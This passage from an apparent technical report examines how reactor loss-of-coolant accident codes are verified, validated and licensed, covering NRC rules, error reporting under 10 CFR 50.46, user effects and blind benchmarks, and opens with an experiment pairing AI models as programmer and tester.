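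These failures led the researchers to try separating the two jobs. One model wrote the program, and another wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code, and decided when to submit. In one run, Fable's first program matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but Astra found failures with other loads and grids. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should shift every point equally, but a point in the middle moved incorrectly. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. Like the bar with constant conductivity, the uniform stretch had not exercised the faulty part. Fable corrected the derivative, and the final program passed the independent evaluation.

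With Astra as programmer and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 programs (93%) were correct, compared with 82% when Astra worked alone and could not run its code. Part of that gain may come from running and revising the program rather than from having a separate tester, since the researchers did not try Astra as a single agent that tests its own work. The separate tester also approved six programs that were wrong, and ten when the roles were reversed.

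Hamdi and colleagues judged whether each program was correct by comparing its output with a reference program's output on fixed inputs. This method can miss faults that those inputs don't trigger, and it relies on the reference program being right. Hamdi and colleagues list known solutions and convergence studies among the checks they want to add.

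## How the United States accepts codes for reactor cooling accidents

Manufactured solutions work poorly for codes that follow water and steam through a whole reactor, so the US government judges these codes on wider evidence. The most demanding rules deal with the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks, the water around the fuel boils and escapes, and the emergency system has to get new water to the fuel before the metal cladding overheats. Nobody has tested this by breaking the main pipe of a working power station, so the plant's owner has to show by calculation that the emergency system would succeed.

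### SATAN and the hearing of 1972

The first codes for reactor cooling accidents were crude. Tom Wellock, historian of the NRC, describes one from 1959 that fit on 166 punched cards, covered a single fuel rod and took minutes to produce one data point. The FLASH code, from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, later divided a whole reactor system into three volumes, because a finer division could have taken days to run. Engineers were nevertheless confident that such codes would show that reactor designs were overly conservative.

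In 1970 Westinghouse presented SATAN, a code that filled 70 volumes. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, found errors in it that Westinghouse had evidently missed, and these indicated that the company's emergency cooling system might fail in an accident. Wellock does not say whether they were programming mistakes or wrong methods. The AEC did not have its own computer at the time, so one of its engineers, Norm Lauben, would drive to the National Bureau of Standards in the morning to submit a run of another code, the 12,000-line RELAP-3, and return after lunch for the results.

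The trouble with SATAN helped lead to a major hearing in 1972 on the emergency cooling systems and the codes. According to Wellock, the hearing revealed how "embarrassingly uncertain and rudimentary" the codes were. The AEC and then the NRC invested heavily in better ones, including RELAP5, which engineers still use worldwide.

### Two ways to show that the fuel stays cool enough

The rule that followed in 1974 sets limits on the calculated results. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* on a small reactor designed by NuScale lists them. The peak cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may consume at most 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The reaction between metal and steam may release at most 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the emergency system must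 keep removing heat for as long as the fuel's radioactivity produces it. A petitioner later asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on burst fuel rods, 1% in a small break and 10% in a large one, but the agency refused in 2025.

Because the codes of the early 1970s were so uncertain, the AEC also told applicants how to do the calculations. Appendix K to the regulation prescribes assumptions that mostly raise the calculated temperature. For example, applicants must assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20% higher than a 1971 standard predicts. Applicants who use these assumptions do not have to work out how uncertain their code is.

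Such assumptions protect against a faulty program only if the fault is small. In the earlier fuel-rod example, counting the cooling surface twice cut the calculated temperature rise above the steam from 800 to 400 degrees. Adding 20% to the heat raises that figure to 480 degrees, which is still far too low. A pessimistic formula in one part of a calculation also does not make the whole calculation pessimistic, since another part may err in the other direction.

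Since 1988 the NRC has also allowed applicants to calculate the accident realistically if they state the uncertainty and show, in the words of the NRC's guidance, a "high probability" that the results stay within the limits. Appendix K remains available, and NuScale chose it for the version of its accident model that it submitted in January 2023.

NuScale's calculations never show the water falling below the top of the fuel, so its model leaves out the swelling, bursting and oxidation of overheated cladding. The NRC therefore limited its review to accidents in which the fuel stays covered. If a calculation shows the water falling lower, NuScale has to add the missing physics and submit the model again. However, the code itself calculates the water level that determines whether the code is valid. An error that made the calculated level too high could hide an accident that the model does not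 cover, so experiments that measure the water level are especially important for this code.

### From the purpose of the code to its tests

Since the mid-2000s, two companion documents have described how to develop a code for accident analysis and how to judge it. Regulatory Guide 1.203 is for developers, and section 15.0.2 of the Standard Review Plan is for the NRC's reviewers (NRC, 2006). Neither is law, and an applicant may justify another approach. Both apply to an evaluation model, which includes the code or codes, the inputs, the assumptions, any calculation done outside the codes, and the procedure for passing results from one code to the next.

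The guide asks developers to first specify the accident, the type of plant, and the calculated quantity used to judge whether the plant is safe. They then list the physical phenomena in that accident and rank them by their effect on that quantity, usually in a phenomena identification and ranking table. Under section 15.0.2, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (NRC, 2005), a highly ranked phenomenon needs a relatively accurate model and a detailed assessment, while a minor one can have a rougher model. A code that serves several kinds of accident needs a separate ranking for each. The first rankings can rely heavily on expert opinion, so reviewers expect developers to revise them as results from experiments and calculations come in.

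Next, the developers assemble data from experiments. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon, such as the flow of steam through a break, and an integral test reproduces a whole cooling system on a smaller scale. Many of the classic data come from Idaho. *Verification and Validation Strategy for LWRS Tools* (Stoots, Larson and colleagues, 2012) describes Semiscale, which had the full height of a plant but used electrically heated imitation fuel with a maximum power of 2 megawatts. LOFT, which ran from 1976 to 1985, had a real 55-megawatt reactor that represented a commercial one of 1,000 megawatts.

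Developers have to show that results from a scale model apply to the plant. The time water takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height, so flows driven by gravity take half as long in a model a quarter as tall. The APEX facility at Oregon State University, a quarter-height model of a Westinghouse plant, runs at half the plant's time scale. No model reproduces every ratio correctly. A pipe with a tenth of the diameter has ten times as much wall area for each litre of water, so heat stored in the metal boils off a larger share of the water. Developers have to identify such distortions and estimate how they affect the comparison.

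Experiments also cover only the accidents that researchers chose to study. Semiscale and LOFT first concentrated on a complete break of a main pipe, which was considered the worst case at the time. In 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island lost its water through a much smaller opening, and researchers worldwide immediately turned to small and medium breaks, as Stoots and colleagues recount. Even an excellent record on large breaks gave little reason to trust a code's predictions for that accident.

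The third stage is to build the evaluation model. The equations for conservation of mass, momentum and energy are exact apart from the assumptions behind them, but there are more unknowns than equations. Developers supply the missing equations with formulas for friction, heat transfer and similar processes, which are often fitted to experiments and apply over much narrower ranges. The NRC's example is a formula that makes heat flow proportional to the difference in temperature. It works for warm metal in water but leaves out radiation, which matters for very hot metal. The model also needs enough detail to answer the question. If it treats flow along a pipe as one-dimensional, it cannot represent hot water lying on top of cold water in a horizontal pipe.

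Finally, the developers compare each fitted formula with separate-effects tests over the full range of accident conditions, and then compare the complete code with integral tests. They must use one frozen version of the code throughout, with the same options as in the plant calculation, because even a small change can affect results that seemed unrelated to it. They must also compare the code's results with exact solutions "where possible", and reviewers check that the numerical method conserves mass, momentum and energy. Measurements from real plants can usually serve only as supporting evidence, since plant instruments rarely provide enough detail to test a particular formula.

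The most useful rule in this stage requires developers to compare the code's predictions with every important measurement from a test, including those that do not decide whether the plant is safe. In one case the NRC cites, a code got the proportion of steam in the core wrong as water refilled it, but still predicted the peak cladding temperature well because two errors cancelled. An engineer who looked only at the temperature would have missed these errors, which might well not cancel in a plant of a different size.

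### What reviewers can learn from the documents

Section 15.0.2 asks for a good deal of paper, and most of it answers questions that a plot of temperature against time cannot.

| Document | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Overview of the evaluation model | Which steps take place outside the program, and where one code passes results to another |
| Accident description and ranking | Whether the code has a model for everything that matters in this accident |
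| Code assessment | Whether the tests cover the accident's conditions, and whether the developers set their pass criteria |
| Uncertainty analysis | Whether the possible error is smaller than the distance to the safety limit |
| Theory manual | Whether the equations are the right ones, where each fitted formula came from and how far it holds |
| User manual | Whether it tells analysts clearly how to set up the plant and which options to avoid |
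| Quality assurance plan | How the developers control versions, and what they do when someone finds an error |

Applicants with an Appendix K model do not have to supply the uncertainty analysis. The documents must be clear enough for a qualified engineer to follow without asking the author. A theory manual that met this standard might have kept the Reactor Safety Study team from misreading PIPESTRESS.

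A document can also be wrong, as the SASSI manual was about the subtraction method, so a formula's stated limits are worth little without the tests in the code assessment. The NRC also wants some limits built into the program, which should stop with an error message if an input is missing or out of range, but it accepts an independent check of the input instead.

At least one later edition relaxes the requirements slightly. The 2005 text requires developers to perform separate-effects and integral tests. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, in a 2013 draft for another small reactor, mPower, requires new tests only where existing knowledge and data are insufficient. This is reasonable for a well-studied phenomenon, but the applicant and the reviewer must agree on what counts as sufficient.

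### Quality assurance and software bought from others

A code used for reactor licensing must be maintained under a quality assurance programme that meets Appendix B, a set of general rules from 1970 for safety equipment. For software, the programme must cover design, documentation, testing, version control and error correction. Reviewers may audit how the developer applies the programme, and they look for independent peer review at the main steps. The NRC wants the peer review team to include programmers, users and outside experts, partly because outsiders can spot deficiencies that many large reactor codes share.

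In 2000, the NRC published procedures for its own cooling codes. If the agency wants a new model, such as one of the flow through a broken pipe, someone other than the author first checks that the mathematics represents the physics, then that the program design matches the mathematics, and then that the program matches the design. Programmers test small units of about 100 lines separately before combining them. After the developers have run their tests, people who did not write the code, preferably NRC staff, can rerun them on the agency's computers and add their own. Developers cannot tune the code to these extra tests if they do not know them in advance.

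In these procedures, the NRC uses "validation" broadly. The term includes comparisons with theoretical solutions, which this report calls code verification, and comparisons with other validated programs, which Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf considered an improper form of validation.

Many suppliers of general engineering software have no Appendix B programme. An owner who wants to use such a program for safety work can "dedicate" it, which means showing that it is as trustworthy for that purpose as one developed under Appendix B. The owner identifies the characteristics that matter, such as the accuracy of a particular stress calculation, and checks them by testing the program, surveying the supplier's working methods or examining the program's past performance. Testing gives the best evidence about the program itself, and the ADLPIPE case showed that a record of use can prove little.

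### Why 59 runs are enough, and for what

A realistic calculation has inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as the conductivity of the fuel or the friction in a broken pipe. An analyst gives each of these inputs a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws a random value for each input and runs the code. The aim is often a "95/95" statement, meaning 95% confidence that the highest result from these runs lies above at least 95% of the results the inputs could produce.

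To find the number of runs, let T be the temperature that 5% of all possible runs would exceed. A single random run has a 0.95 chance of staying at or below T, so n independent runs all stay there with probability 0.95ⁿ. In every other case at least one run exceeds T, and the highest result is then a valid bound. The analyst therefore needs

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The left side is 0.9490 with 58 runs and 0.9515 with 59, so 59 is the smallest number that works. This number does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which explains much of the method's appeal. Testing every combination of just a high and a low value for 40 inputs would take about a trillion runs.

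The highest of 59 results is often higher than it needs to be, with a 45% chance of exceeding even the 99th percentile. With 93 runs, an analyst can use the second-highest result for the same 95/95 statement, which usually gives a bound that varies less. But the analyst has to choose the procedure beforehand. Someone who does 59 runs, finds the result too high, does another 59 and reports the lower of the two maxima has only about 90% confidence, because 0.9515² is about 0.905.

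The formula accounts for the chance that the sampled inputs were unusually favorable. It assumes that the input distributions are right, and it does not test the program. Suppose that a coding fault makes every calculated temperature 160 degrees too low, as in the first example of a plausible but wrong answer. If the highest of 59 runs is 1,150 °C, that is a valid bound on what the faulty program would calculate, and it is below the limit. The equations in the manual would have given 1,310 °C for the same run. Even a million runs would not correct the error, because they would only estimate the faulty program's output distribution more precisely.

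### A review from application to approval

In April 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation of the electricity industry, asked the NRC to approve an analysis for plants that want to keep fuel in the reactor longer. Uranium fuel that has produced a great deal of energy can crumble in a loss-of-coolant accident. If the cladding bursts, fragments may escape, and their paths are very hard to calculate. EPRI therefore set out to show that the cladding would not burst after a small or medium break. For large breaks, it argued separately that operators would detect a leaking pipe and shut the reactor down in time.

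The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes the review of an EPRI analysis that used three composite plants, for Westinghouse reactors with two, three and four cooling loops, instead of analysing each plant. EPRI gave the most important inputs unfavourable values. A real plant that lies within all these bounds can use the result without its own detailed analysis.

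The calculations followed a Westinghouse method that the NRC was still reviewing, and the method changed during the review. EPRI answered the staff's questions in May and October 2025, and in the second reply it corrected how it had applied the method. It also replaced all the original calculations of cladding rupture with new ones. The NRC therefore eventually accepted different figures from those in the application. The staff had required the analysis to match the approved version of the method, which is the same principle as testing a single frozen version of a code.

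The staff also considered whether the composite plants were worse than real ones. The four-loop composite's peak cladding temperature was 76 °F higher than that of the worst real plant in the comparison, and the three-loop composite's was 134 °F higher. The two-loop composite's was only 7 °F higher, and the staff noted that there were few two-loop plants to compare. All of these temperatures are calculated, so the margins show that EPRI chose severe inputs. They do not measure errors in the program, which would affect the calculations for both the composite and the real plants.

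The NRC accepted the analysis, but with conditions:

- An owner must show that the plant lies within the composite's bounds. If one value falls outside, the owner must show that enough margin remains or do a separate analysis.
- Nobody may use the result for a two-loop plant until the NRC has approved the underlying Westinghouse method for such plants.
- Each owner must confirm the fuel data with a code that the NRC has approved for the fuel in question.

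The third condition concerns EPRI's fuel data, which came from PAD5, a Westinghouse code that the NRC had not approved for fuel used as long as EPRI proposed. The staff accepted the analysis because the condition requires an approved code to check the data later. If the data turn out not to be severe enough, the owner may have to repeat the calculation.

With those limits, the NRC concluded with 95% probability at 95% confidence that the cladding of this fuel would not burst. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, because the public version of the evaluation blacks out the calculated results and part of the description of the uncertainty analysis. The approval covers only burst cladding, and an owner still has to show by other means that the plant meets the temperature and oxidation limits.

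### Whether the process protects old codes

Critics call American licensing slow and expensive. NuScale sent the NRC the first version of its accident model in December 2016 and was submitting a revision three years later (NuScale, 2019). In January 2023 it submitted another revision for the larger reactor that followed. The NRC had already approved an earlier version of the method, but it took until the end of July to accept the new one for detailed review, and it dates the finished evaluation to January 2025, two years after the submission.

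The process also gives developers a reason to keep their existing codes. When an applicant modifies an approved model, reviewers can often examine only the new material, but a wholly new model needs a full review. A developer who improves a frozen code may have to repeat its tests. NuScale's code, NRELAP5, descends from the RELAP-3 that Lauben ran at the Bureau of Standards.

The NRC already adjusts its review to the size of the change, the complexity of the accident and how conservative the calculation is. A corrected friction formula may need only some of the original tests, plus a few others to check that nothing else has changed. Those extra tests are worthwhile because Hatton found that routine improvements to a seismic package could leave only one or two significant figures unchanged. Old reactor codes also have decades of comparison with experiments, which is a better reason to prefer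 them than familiarity. Reviews can also be faster than their reputation suggests. Power Magazine reports that the NRC finished reviewing NuScale's whole design less than two years after accepting the application, at less than the expected cost.

The complaint is stronger for new types of reactor. In its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC concedes that applicants with such designs often lack a large body of experiments when they first apply. Requiring as much evidence for these designs as for existing plants would mean expensive tests and delay, though some of the reactors are being built to produce the missing data.

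At present, an owner generally needs the NRC's approval to depart from a method described in the plant's safety report. A proposed section, 10 CFR 50.221, would let an owner set up a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular method, the owner could change that method without further approval if the new version met the programme's criteria. The NRC would then mainly judge how an owner decides that a code is credible, and would examine the code itself less often. The NRC rejects a single generic programme for all codes because their physics and uncertainties differ too much.

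The same proposal would add Appendix T, an optional replacement for Appendix B. The NRC reports complaints that Appendix B has had no substantive update since 1970 and does not explicitly address software quality. Appendix T would include requirements for design and analysis software, but only applicants who repeat an earlier plant design could use it. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), from the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS), generally supports the proposal and suggests opening Appendix T to the first plant of a design as well. It also warns that removing prescriptive requirements could unintentionally introduce new vulnerabilities.

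Hatton's survey of source code found that the rate of serious faults did not depend on whether a company had a quality system, which is a reason for caution about judging the process instead of the code. The proposed programmes would demand more than the quality systems he saw, since owners would have to test their models and show that the results met set criteria. But the owner would do the testing and decide whether a new version had passed. Government staff found the errors in SATAN by examining Westinghouse's code, and under the proposal they would have less occasion to examine later versions of an approved code.

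The NRC may also have fewer people able to do so. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports high staff turnover and a budget plan that would cut nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". A shortage of reviewers could support the proposal, because those who remain could concentrate on the riskiest methods, but it is also an argument against it, because judging whether a company's programme would catch a subtle fault takes at least as much experience as judging a single code.

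In early October 2026 the method-change rule was still a proposal. The NRC had by then completed a different reform, which lets applicants for commercial reactors draw on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The NRC says it will still review each commercial application independently. Until the July proposal becomes final, an owner who wants to replace an accepted accident code with a better one still has to follow the existing route, which involves freezing the code version, submitting documents and answering questions from the staff.

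## Errors found in codes after they were accepted

Engineers still find faults in reactor cooling codes long after a regulator has accepted them. In the United States, reactor owners must report every fault that affects the calculated temperature. This requirement is in 10 CFR 50.46, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, which also sets the 2,200 °F limit on peak cladding temperature. Many of the reports are public, so anyone can see what kinds of error were missed during the acceptance process.

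### How the rule counts errors

An owner must estimate how much each change or error moves the peak cladding temperature and report the estimates to the NRC at least once a year. This covers changes to the accepted evaluation model, errors in it, and mistakes in applying it, such as a wrong input. A change or error is significant if it moves the peak by more than 50 °F (28 °C). Several smaller ones are also significant if the absolute values of their effects add up to more than 50 °F. The owner must report significant changes or errors within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or another way of showing that the plant complies. If the corrected temperature is over the limit, the owner must propose immediate steps.

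Suppose an owner finds one error that made the calculated peak temperature 40 °F too low and another that made it 30 °F too high. Correcting both raises the peak by 40 − 30 = 10 °F, but under the rule the sizes of the two errors are added, giving 40 + 30 = 70 °F. Neither error is significant alone, but together they are, so the owner must report them within 30 days.

There are good reasons to ignore the signs, although the rule gives none. The two figures are estimates. If each could be wrong by half, the first correction lies between +20 and +60 °F and the second between −15 and −45 °F, so the net change could be from −25 to +45 °F. Errors that cancel in one accident may not cancel in another, for example when a smaller pipe breaks. And because the NRC accepted a particular model, 70 °F is a better measure than 10 °F of how much the corrections have changed that model.

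### Fifteen changes and errors at Limerick

Limerick is a plant in Pennsylvania with two boiling-water reactors. *10 CFR 50.46 Annual Report* (Para, 2025), a letter from the plant's owner, Constellation, lists 15 changes and errors reported since a February 2011 analysis of one fuel design. That analysis gave a peak temperature of 1,880 °F. Constellation estimated the effect of eight of the changes and errors at 0 °F. The table shows the other seven.

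| Reported | Fault or change | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Misused coefficients for where gamma rays deposit their energy | +45 °F |
| 2011 | Too little gamma-ray heating of the metal channel around the fuel | +5 °F |
| 2012 | New fuel model, because the old one ignored a loss of conductivity with use | +45 °F |
| 2014 | Logic error in how much emergency water reaches the core | +10 °F |
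| 2014 | Assumed pressure difference that could give too much cooling by steam | +20 °F |
| 2014 | Wrong pressure in the limit on water flowing down against rising steam | −20 °F |
| 2017 | Wrong leakage through the plate at the bottom of the fuel | +30 °F |

Together, these corrections raise the calculated peak by 135 °F, to 2,015 °F. The 2011 analysis put the peak 320 °F below the limit, and the corrections have used about two-fifths of that margin. The absolute values of the corrections add up to 175 °F.

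The 2012 change was below the 50 °F threshold, but the owner sent it to the NRC in a 30-day report, presumably because the errors from 2011 brought the running total to 95 °F. The three errors from 2014 add up to exactly 50 °F, so they do not exceed the threshold. The rule does not specify when a running total restarts from zero, so it is unclear whether the 30 °F from 2017 should be added to them.

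Six of the seven corrections raised the temperature. If corrections were equally likely to go either way, six or more out of seven would raise it about one time in 16. One possible reason is that companies round their estimates upwards to be safe. A more worrying one is that developers look harder for mistakes when a result is uncomfortably high, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that lower it. The Limerick figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

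### How four of the problems came to light

The simplest fault was a typing mistake in S-RELAP5, a code from the fuel supplier Framatome. When cladding swells in an accident, broken fuel can slide down into the wider part of the tube. The packing factor is the share of that space the fuel fills, and a higher value means more hot fuel behind the same length of cladding. *Annual Reporting of Changes and Errors in Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Elliott, 2025), which covers Framatome's models for 2024, reports that the documented packing factor formula was correct but someone mistyped it when adding it to the code. Framatome put the effect at 0 °F.

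*Changes to the Westinghouse and Framatome ECCS Evaluation Models*, Ameren Missouri's report for the Callaway reactor in Missouri, includes the same fault. It states that Framatome identified the fault in 2024, corrected it and found no effect on Callaway's peak temperature. Neither company says when the fault was introduced or what led Framatome to it. The manual had the right formula, so testing that one routine against a hand calculation could have exposed the difference.

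At the Limerick nuclear plant, someone preparing input for the SAFER code made a mistake converting a value from metric units. The value describes how easily heat passes from the fuel pellets to the spring that holds them in place. The owner reported the mistake in 2021, ten years after the analysis that contained it, and estimated that it changed the calculated temperature by 0 °F. Testing the program would not have caught the mistake, because the program correctly used the number it received.

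The conductivity error was in the codes' physics. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well the longer it has been in a reactor. According to the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, a chapter of its review of GE Hitachi's Advanced Boiling-Water Reactor (ABWR), the fuel codes it approved before 1999 left this effect out because early test data were inconclusive. At a given power, the temperature difference between the centre and the edge of a pellet is inversely proportional to its conductivity, so a 20% loss increases that difference by 25%. The pellet then starts an accident with more stored heat, which has to pass through the cladding.

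GE Hitachi's accident method dates from 1984, so the omission lasted 28 years before the 2012 correction at Limerick. The NRC had published a notice about the problem in 2009, but the Limerick analysis of February 2011 still used the old fuel model. Better measurements on used fuel revealed the fault, which code verification could not have found.

The fourth case was a change that the plant's owner did not know about for 11 years. In 2011 the fuel supplier replaced the decay heat used in some SAFER calculations with a curve based on a 1979 standard. The new curve may well have been better than the old one, but Limerick's owner, which is legally responsible for reporting changes, never received a notification letter. Its staff discovered the change in 2022, while reviewing the introduction of a new fuel, and the supplier then estimated the effect at 0 °F.

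Conservation checks can help reveal errors like the 2014 logic error that affected emergency water. In that case, the mass of water expected in the system differed from the mass the code calculated.

### What an estimate of 0 °F is worth

The estimated effect of an error is usually zero. *50.46c ECCS Safety Assessment* (Messina, 2024) summarises reports to the NRC from January 2022 to January 2023. The peak cladding temperature was unchanged at 23 of 31 boiling-water reactors. Among 64 pressurised-water reactors, it was unchanged at 59 for large breaks and at 55 for small ones. These totals include plants with no errors to report and plants whose corrections added up to zero. A few plants reported an increase and some had new analyses, but none reported a reduction.

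Companies often use the faulty code itself to estimate the effect of an error found in it. Other faults in the code affect this estimate less than might be expected, because an analyst can run the code with the error and again without it, then take the difference. If an undiscovered fault makes every temperature 160 degrees too low in both runs, the difference is still right. Codes are often better at predicting such differences than at predicting the temperature itself.

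Some of the zeros are also easy to believe, such as the one for a Limerick analysis that used a reactor pressure of 1,063 pounds per square inch instead of 1,068, an error of half a percent. In other cases, zero means too small to matter. Framatome's second error of 2024 could give wrong values for the heat stored in the fuel, but the company recorded 0 °F because it found "no significant differences in licensing calculations".

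Estimates made for one error at a time do not always add up to the combined effect, because the peak temperature is the highest point of a curve. Suppose the cladding heats up twice in an accident, first to 1,880 °F and later to 1,800 °F. Correcting one error adds 70 °F to the later peak, and correcting another adds 30 °F. Either correction alone leaves the later peak below 1,880 °F, so the estimated effect of each on the highest temperature is zero. Together they raise the later peak to 1,900 °F, which is 20 °F above the old maximum. A new calculation with all the corrections would show this increase, but the rule does not automatically require one for small errors.

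Peak temperature is also only one of the limits. An error that keeps the cladding hot for longer without making it hotter changes the peak by 0 °F, but more of the metal oxidises. Messina points out that the rule does not require owners to update their oxidation figure when they report an error. NRC staff therefore made their own estimate for plants where the peak had risen. They assumed the cladding was at its peak temperature whenever it was above 1,600 °F, which overestimates the oxidation. If the reported corrections added up to zero or less, they assumed the earlier margin still held, so this check would miss an error that affected only how long the cladding stayed hot.

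GE Hitachi's ABWR shows how much an estimate can depend on judgement. The NRC certified the design in 1997, and engineers later found errors in its accident model while using the same model for operating plants. In 2016 GE Hitachi reported a total effect of 220 °F. By January 2019 it had removed six entries and the total was 75 °F. Most of this came from deciding which errors applied to the ABWR:

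- Two were input errors that turned out not to be in the ABWR's input.
- Two concerned a move to new computer platforms, which the original analysis had never used.
- One, originally worth about 50 °F, concerned the distribution of power along the fuel when the water falls below its top. In the ABWR analysis the fuel stays covered.
- One was the change of fuel model for the loss of conductivity, originally worth 45 °F.

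NRC staff audited GE Hitachi's records and accepted all six removals, but they disagreed with part of the argument for the last one. The company claimed that fresh fuel was always the worst case, so a loss of conductivity later in its life would not matter. The staff replied that fuel in its second period of operation can be worse. They still accepted the result, because covered fuel would lose the extra heat by boiling more water.

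This is a better safeguard than running the same code again, because the staff checked the estimate against the physics. It still depends on the calculated water level, since two of the removals rely on the fuel staying covered. The stakes were low in this case because, even with the 75 °F added, the ABWR's peak was 1,225 °F, almost 1,000 °F below the limit.

Fully reanalyzing the same fuel with the corrected code would test the accumulated estimates directly. Limerick's newer analysis, from December 2020, gives a peak of 1,940 °F, compared with 2,015 °F for the old analysis plus its corrections. But it covers a different fuel design, so the 75 °F difference does not show whether the corrections were too large.

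### The same code in different hands

Some of the errors at Limerick with zero estimated effect were in the input, not the program. The input also has to be updated when the plant changes. Callaway replaced insulated carbon-steel pipes in the building around its reactor with uninsulated stainless-steel ones. Bare metal absorbs heat from escaping steam, which lowers the pressure in the building and slows the water refilling the core. The owner estimated that this raised the calculated peak cladding temperature by 3 °F.

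The reporting rule covers mistakes in the input, but not reasonable choices. An analyst has to divide the plant into volumes, decide how to connect them and choose among the code's options, and two competent people will do this differently. Nuclear engineers call the resulting spread in answers the user effect.

Suppose the water in a core four metres high has drained to the halfway point. If an analyst models the core as a single volume, that volume is half water and half steam, and a simple code may calculate the cooling at the tops of the rods as if they were wet. If the analyst divides the core into four volumes, the lower two are full of water and the upper two are full of steam, and the code calculates that the cladding in the upper two heats up. The program and the equations are the same in both calculations. Some codes can track the water level inside a volume, but the user may have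 to decide whether to switch that option on.

Committees of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, have discussed user effects since 1991. In *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction*, Ashley, El-Shanawany and colleagues (1998) aimed to describe how organisations dealt with these effects and present a consensus on how to reduce them. Two of the four authors worked for the British and American nuclear regulators. *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* warned that user effects, a "rather subjective element", might become crucial for judging a code's uncertainty if regulators accepted realistic calculations for licensing.

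It is hard to measure the user effect separately from differences between codes. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes an exercise in which six organisations in France, Italy, Germany and Britain calculated the same experiment at the LOBI test facility. The experiment concerned natural circulation, in which hot water rising and cold water sinking drive the flow through the cooling system without pumps. The six teams used five codes, counting two versions of RELAP5 separately, so only one pair of teams can have used the same code. Differences within that pair came from the users, but every other comparison also included differences between the codes' equations. Isolating the user effect would require many teams to use the same frozen code and the same description of the facility.

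The LOBI calculations also took place after the experiment, so they cannot show what the teams would have predicted without seeing the results.

### Predicting an experiment before seeing the result

The Nuclear Energy Agency organises International Standard Problems, in which teams from different countries calculate the same experiment and compare their results with the measurements. Karwat (2000) reviewed the first 43 and listed the facility, its scale, the main measurement uncertainties and the findings for each. In a blind exercise, the organisers give the teams a description of the facility and the starting conditions but withhold the measurements until every team has submitted a calculation. In an open exercise, the teams have the measurements while they work.

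*OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test*, by Choi, Baek and colleagues, describes an experiment at ATLAS, a Korean test facility that imitates the cooling system of the APR1400 reactor. The accident was a break in one of the nozzles through which emergency water enters the reactor vessel, with an opening half the nozzle's cross-sectional area. The teams first calculated the accident blind, and the organisers then collected 16 calculations in the open phase.

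The open and blind phases provide different evidence even if the curves look equally good. Suppose a team has to make five choices, each between two reasonable options, and the 32 possible input models predict peaks at ten-degree intervals from 1,000 to 1,310 °C. If the measured peak is in that range, at least one model will be within five degrees of it. In an open exercise the team can find that model and report excellent agreement. In a blind exercise it has to submit one model, and a random choice would come that close only about once in 32 attempts.

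An open calculation still helps a team find out why a blind one failed. If the team gets much closer to the measurements by revising its input while the code stays frozen, the code was probably not the main problem. The improvement could come from fixing a real mistake, such as a wrong valve setting, or from choosing whichever option happened to fit. The team can find out which by using the revised input model to predict a second experiment blind.

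The blind results are more relevant to safety analysis, because an analyst who calculates a pipe break in a working reactor has no measurements of the accident to adjust the input to. Agreement with experiments in open exercises therefore overstates how well an analyst is likely to predict a real accident. Even blind tests may overstate it, because participants know that others will compare their work, so they may take more care or send their most experienced people.

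Users must make further choices in realistic analyses that state their uncertainty. Kovtonyuk's doctoral thesis at the University of Pisa describes an "uncertainty methodology user effect" in addition to the familiar user effect. In the 59-run method, for example, the analyst may have to choose the range of each uncertain input. Suppose the peak temperature is 1,900 °F and rises by 5 °F for every 1% fall in a heat transfer coefficient. One analyst thinks the coefficient could be off by up to 10% either way, another thinks 30%, and both treat every value in their range as equally likely. The temperature that 5% of results exceed is then 1,945 °F for the first analyst and 2,035 °F for the second. This 90 °F difference is well above the 50 °F threshold for a significant error, but neither analyst has an error to report if both ranges are defensible.

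## How other nuclear regulators and the US medical device regulator judge simulation evidence

Two analysts who use the same accepted code can calculate peak temperatures 90 °F apart without either making an error. A regulator therefore has to decide whether it is accepting a code, a method for using it, or a single calculation. The NRC approves methods, with conditions. In Britain, inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge each use of a method in a safety case, the documents in which an operator argues that its plant is safe. ONR does not approve codes or methods themselves. Its inspectors work under *Assurance of validity of data and models*, guidance that ONR issued in April 2026 to replace an earlier edition called *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods*.

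In France the operator declares a code qualified, and the regulator examines the evidence. The recommendations are in Guide 28, *Qualification of scientific computing tools used in the nuclear safety case* (2017), which the nuclear safety authority, ASN, wrote with its technical adviser, IRSN. The two have since merged into a new authority, ASNR, which still lists the 2017 version. Both countries' regulators also take account of standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which last revised its general requirements for safety assessment in 2016.

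| | What the decision covers | Independent check | Limits of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | One version of a code, for stated accidents | The regulator's experts examine the file, but Guide 28 does not ask anyone to repeat the calculation | The operator derives them from the experiments |
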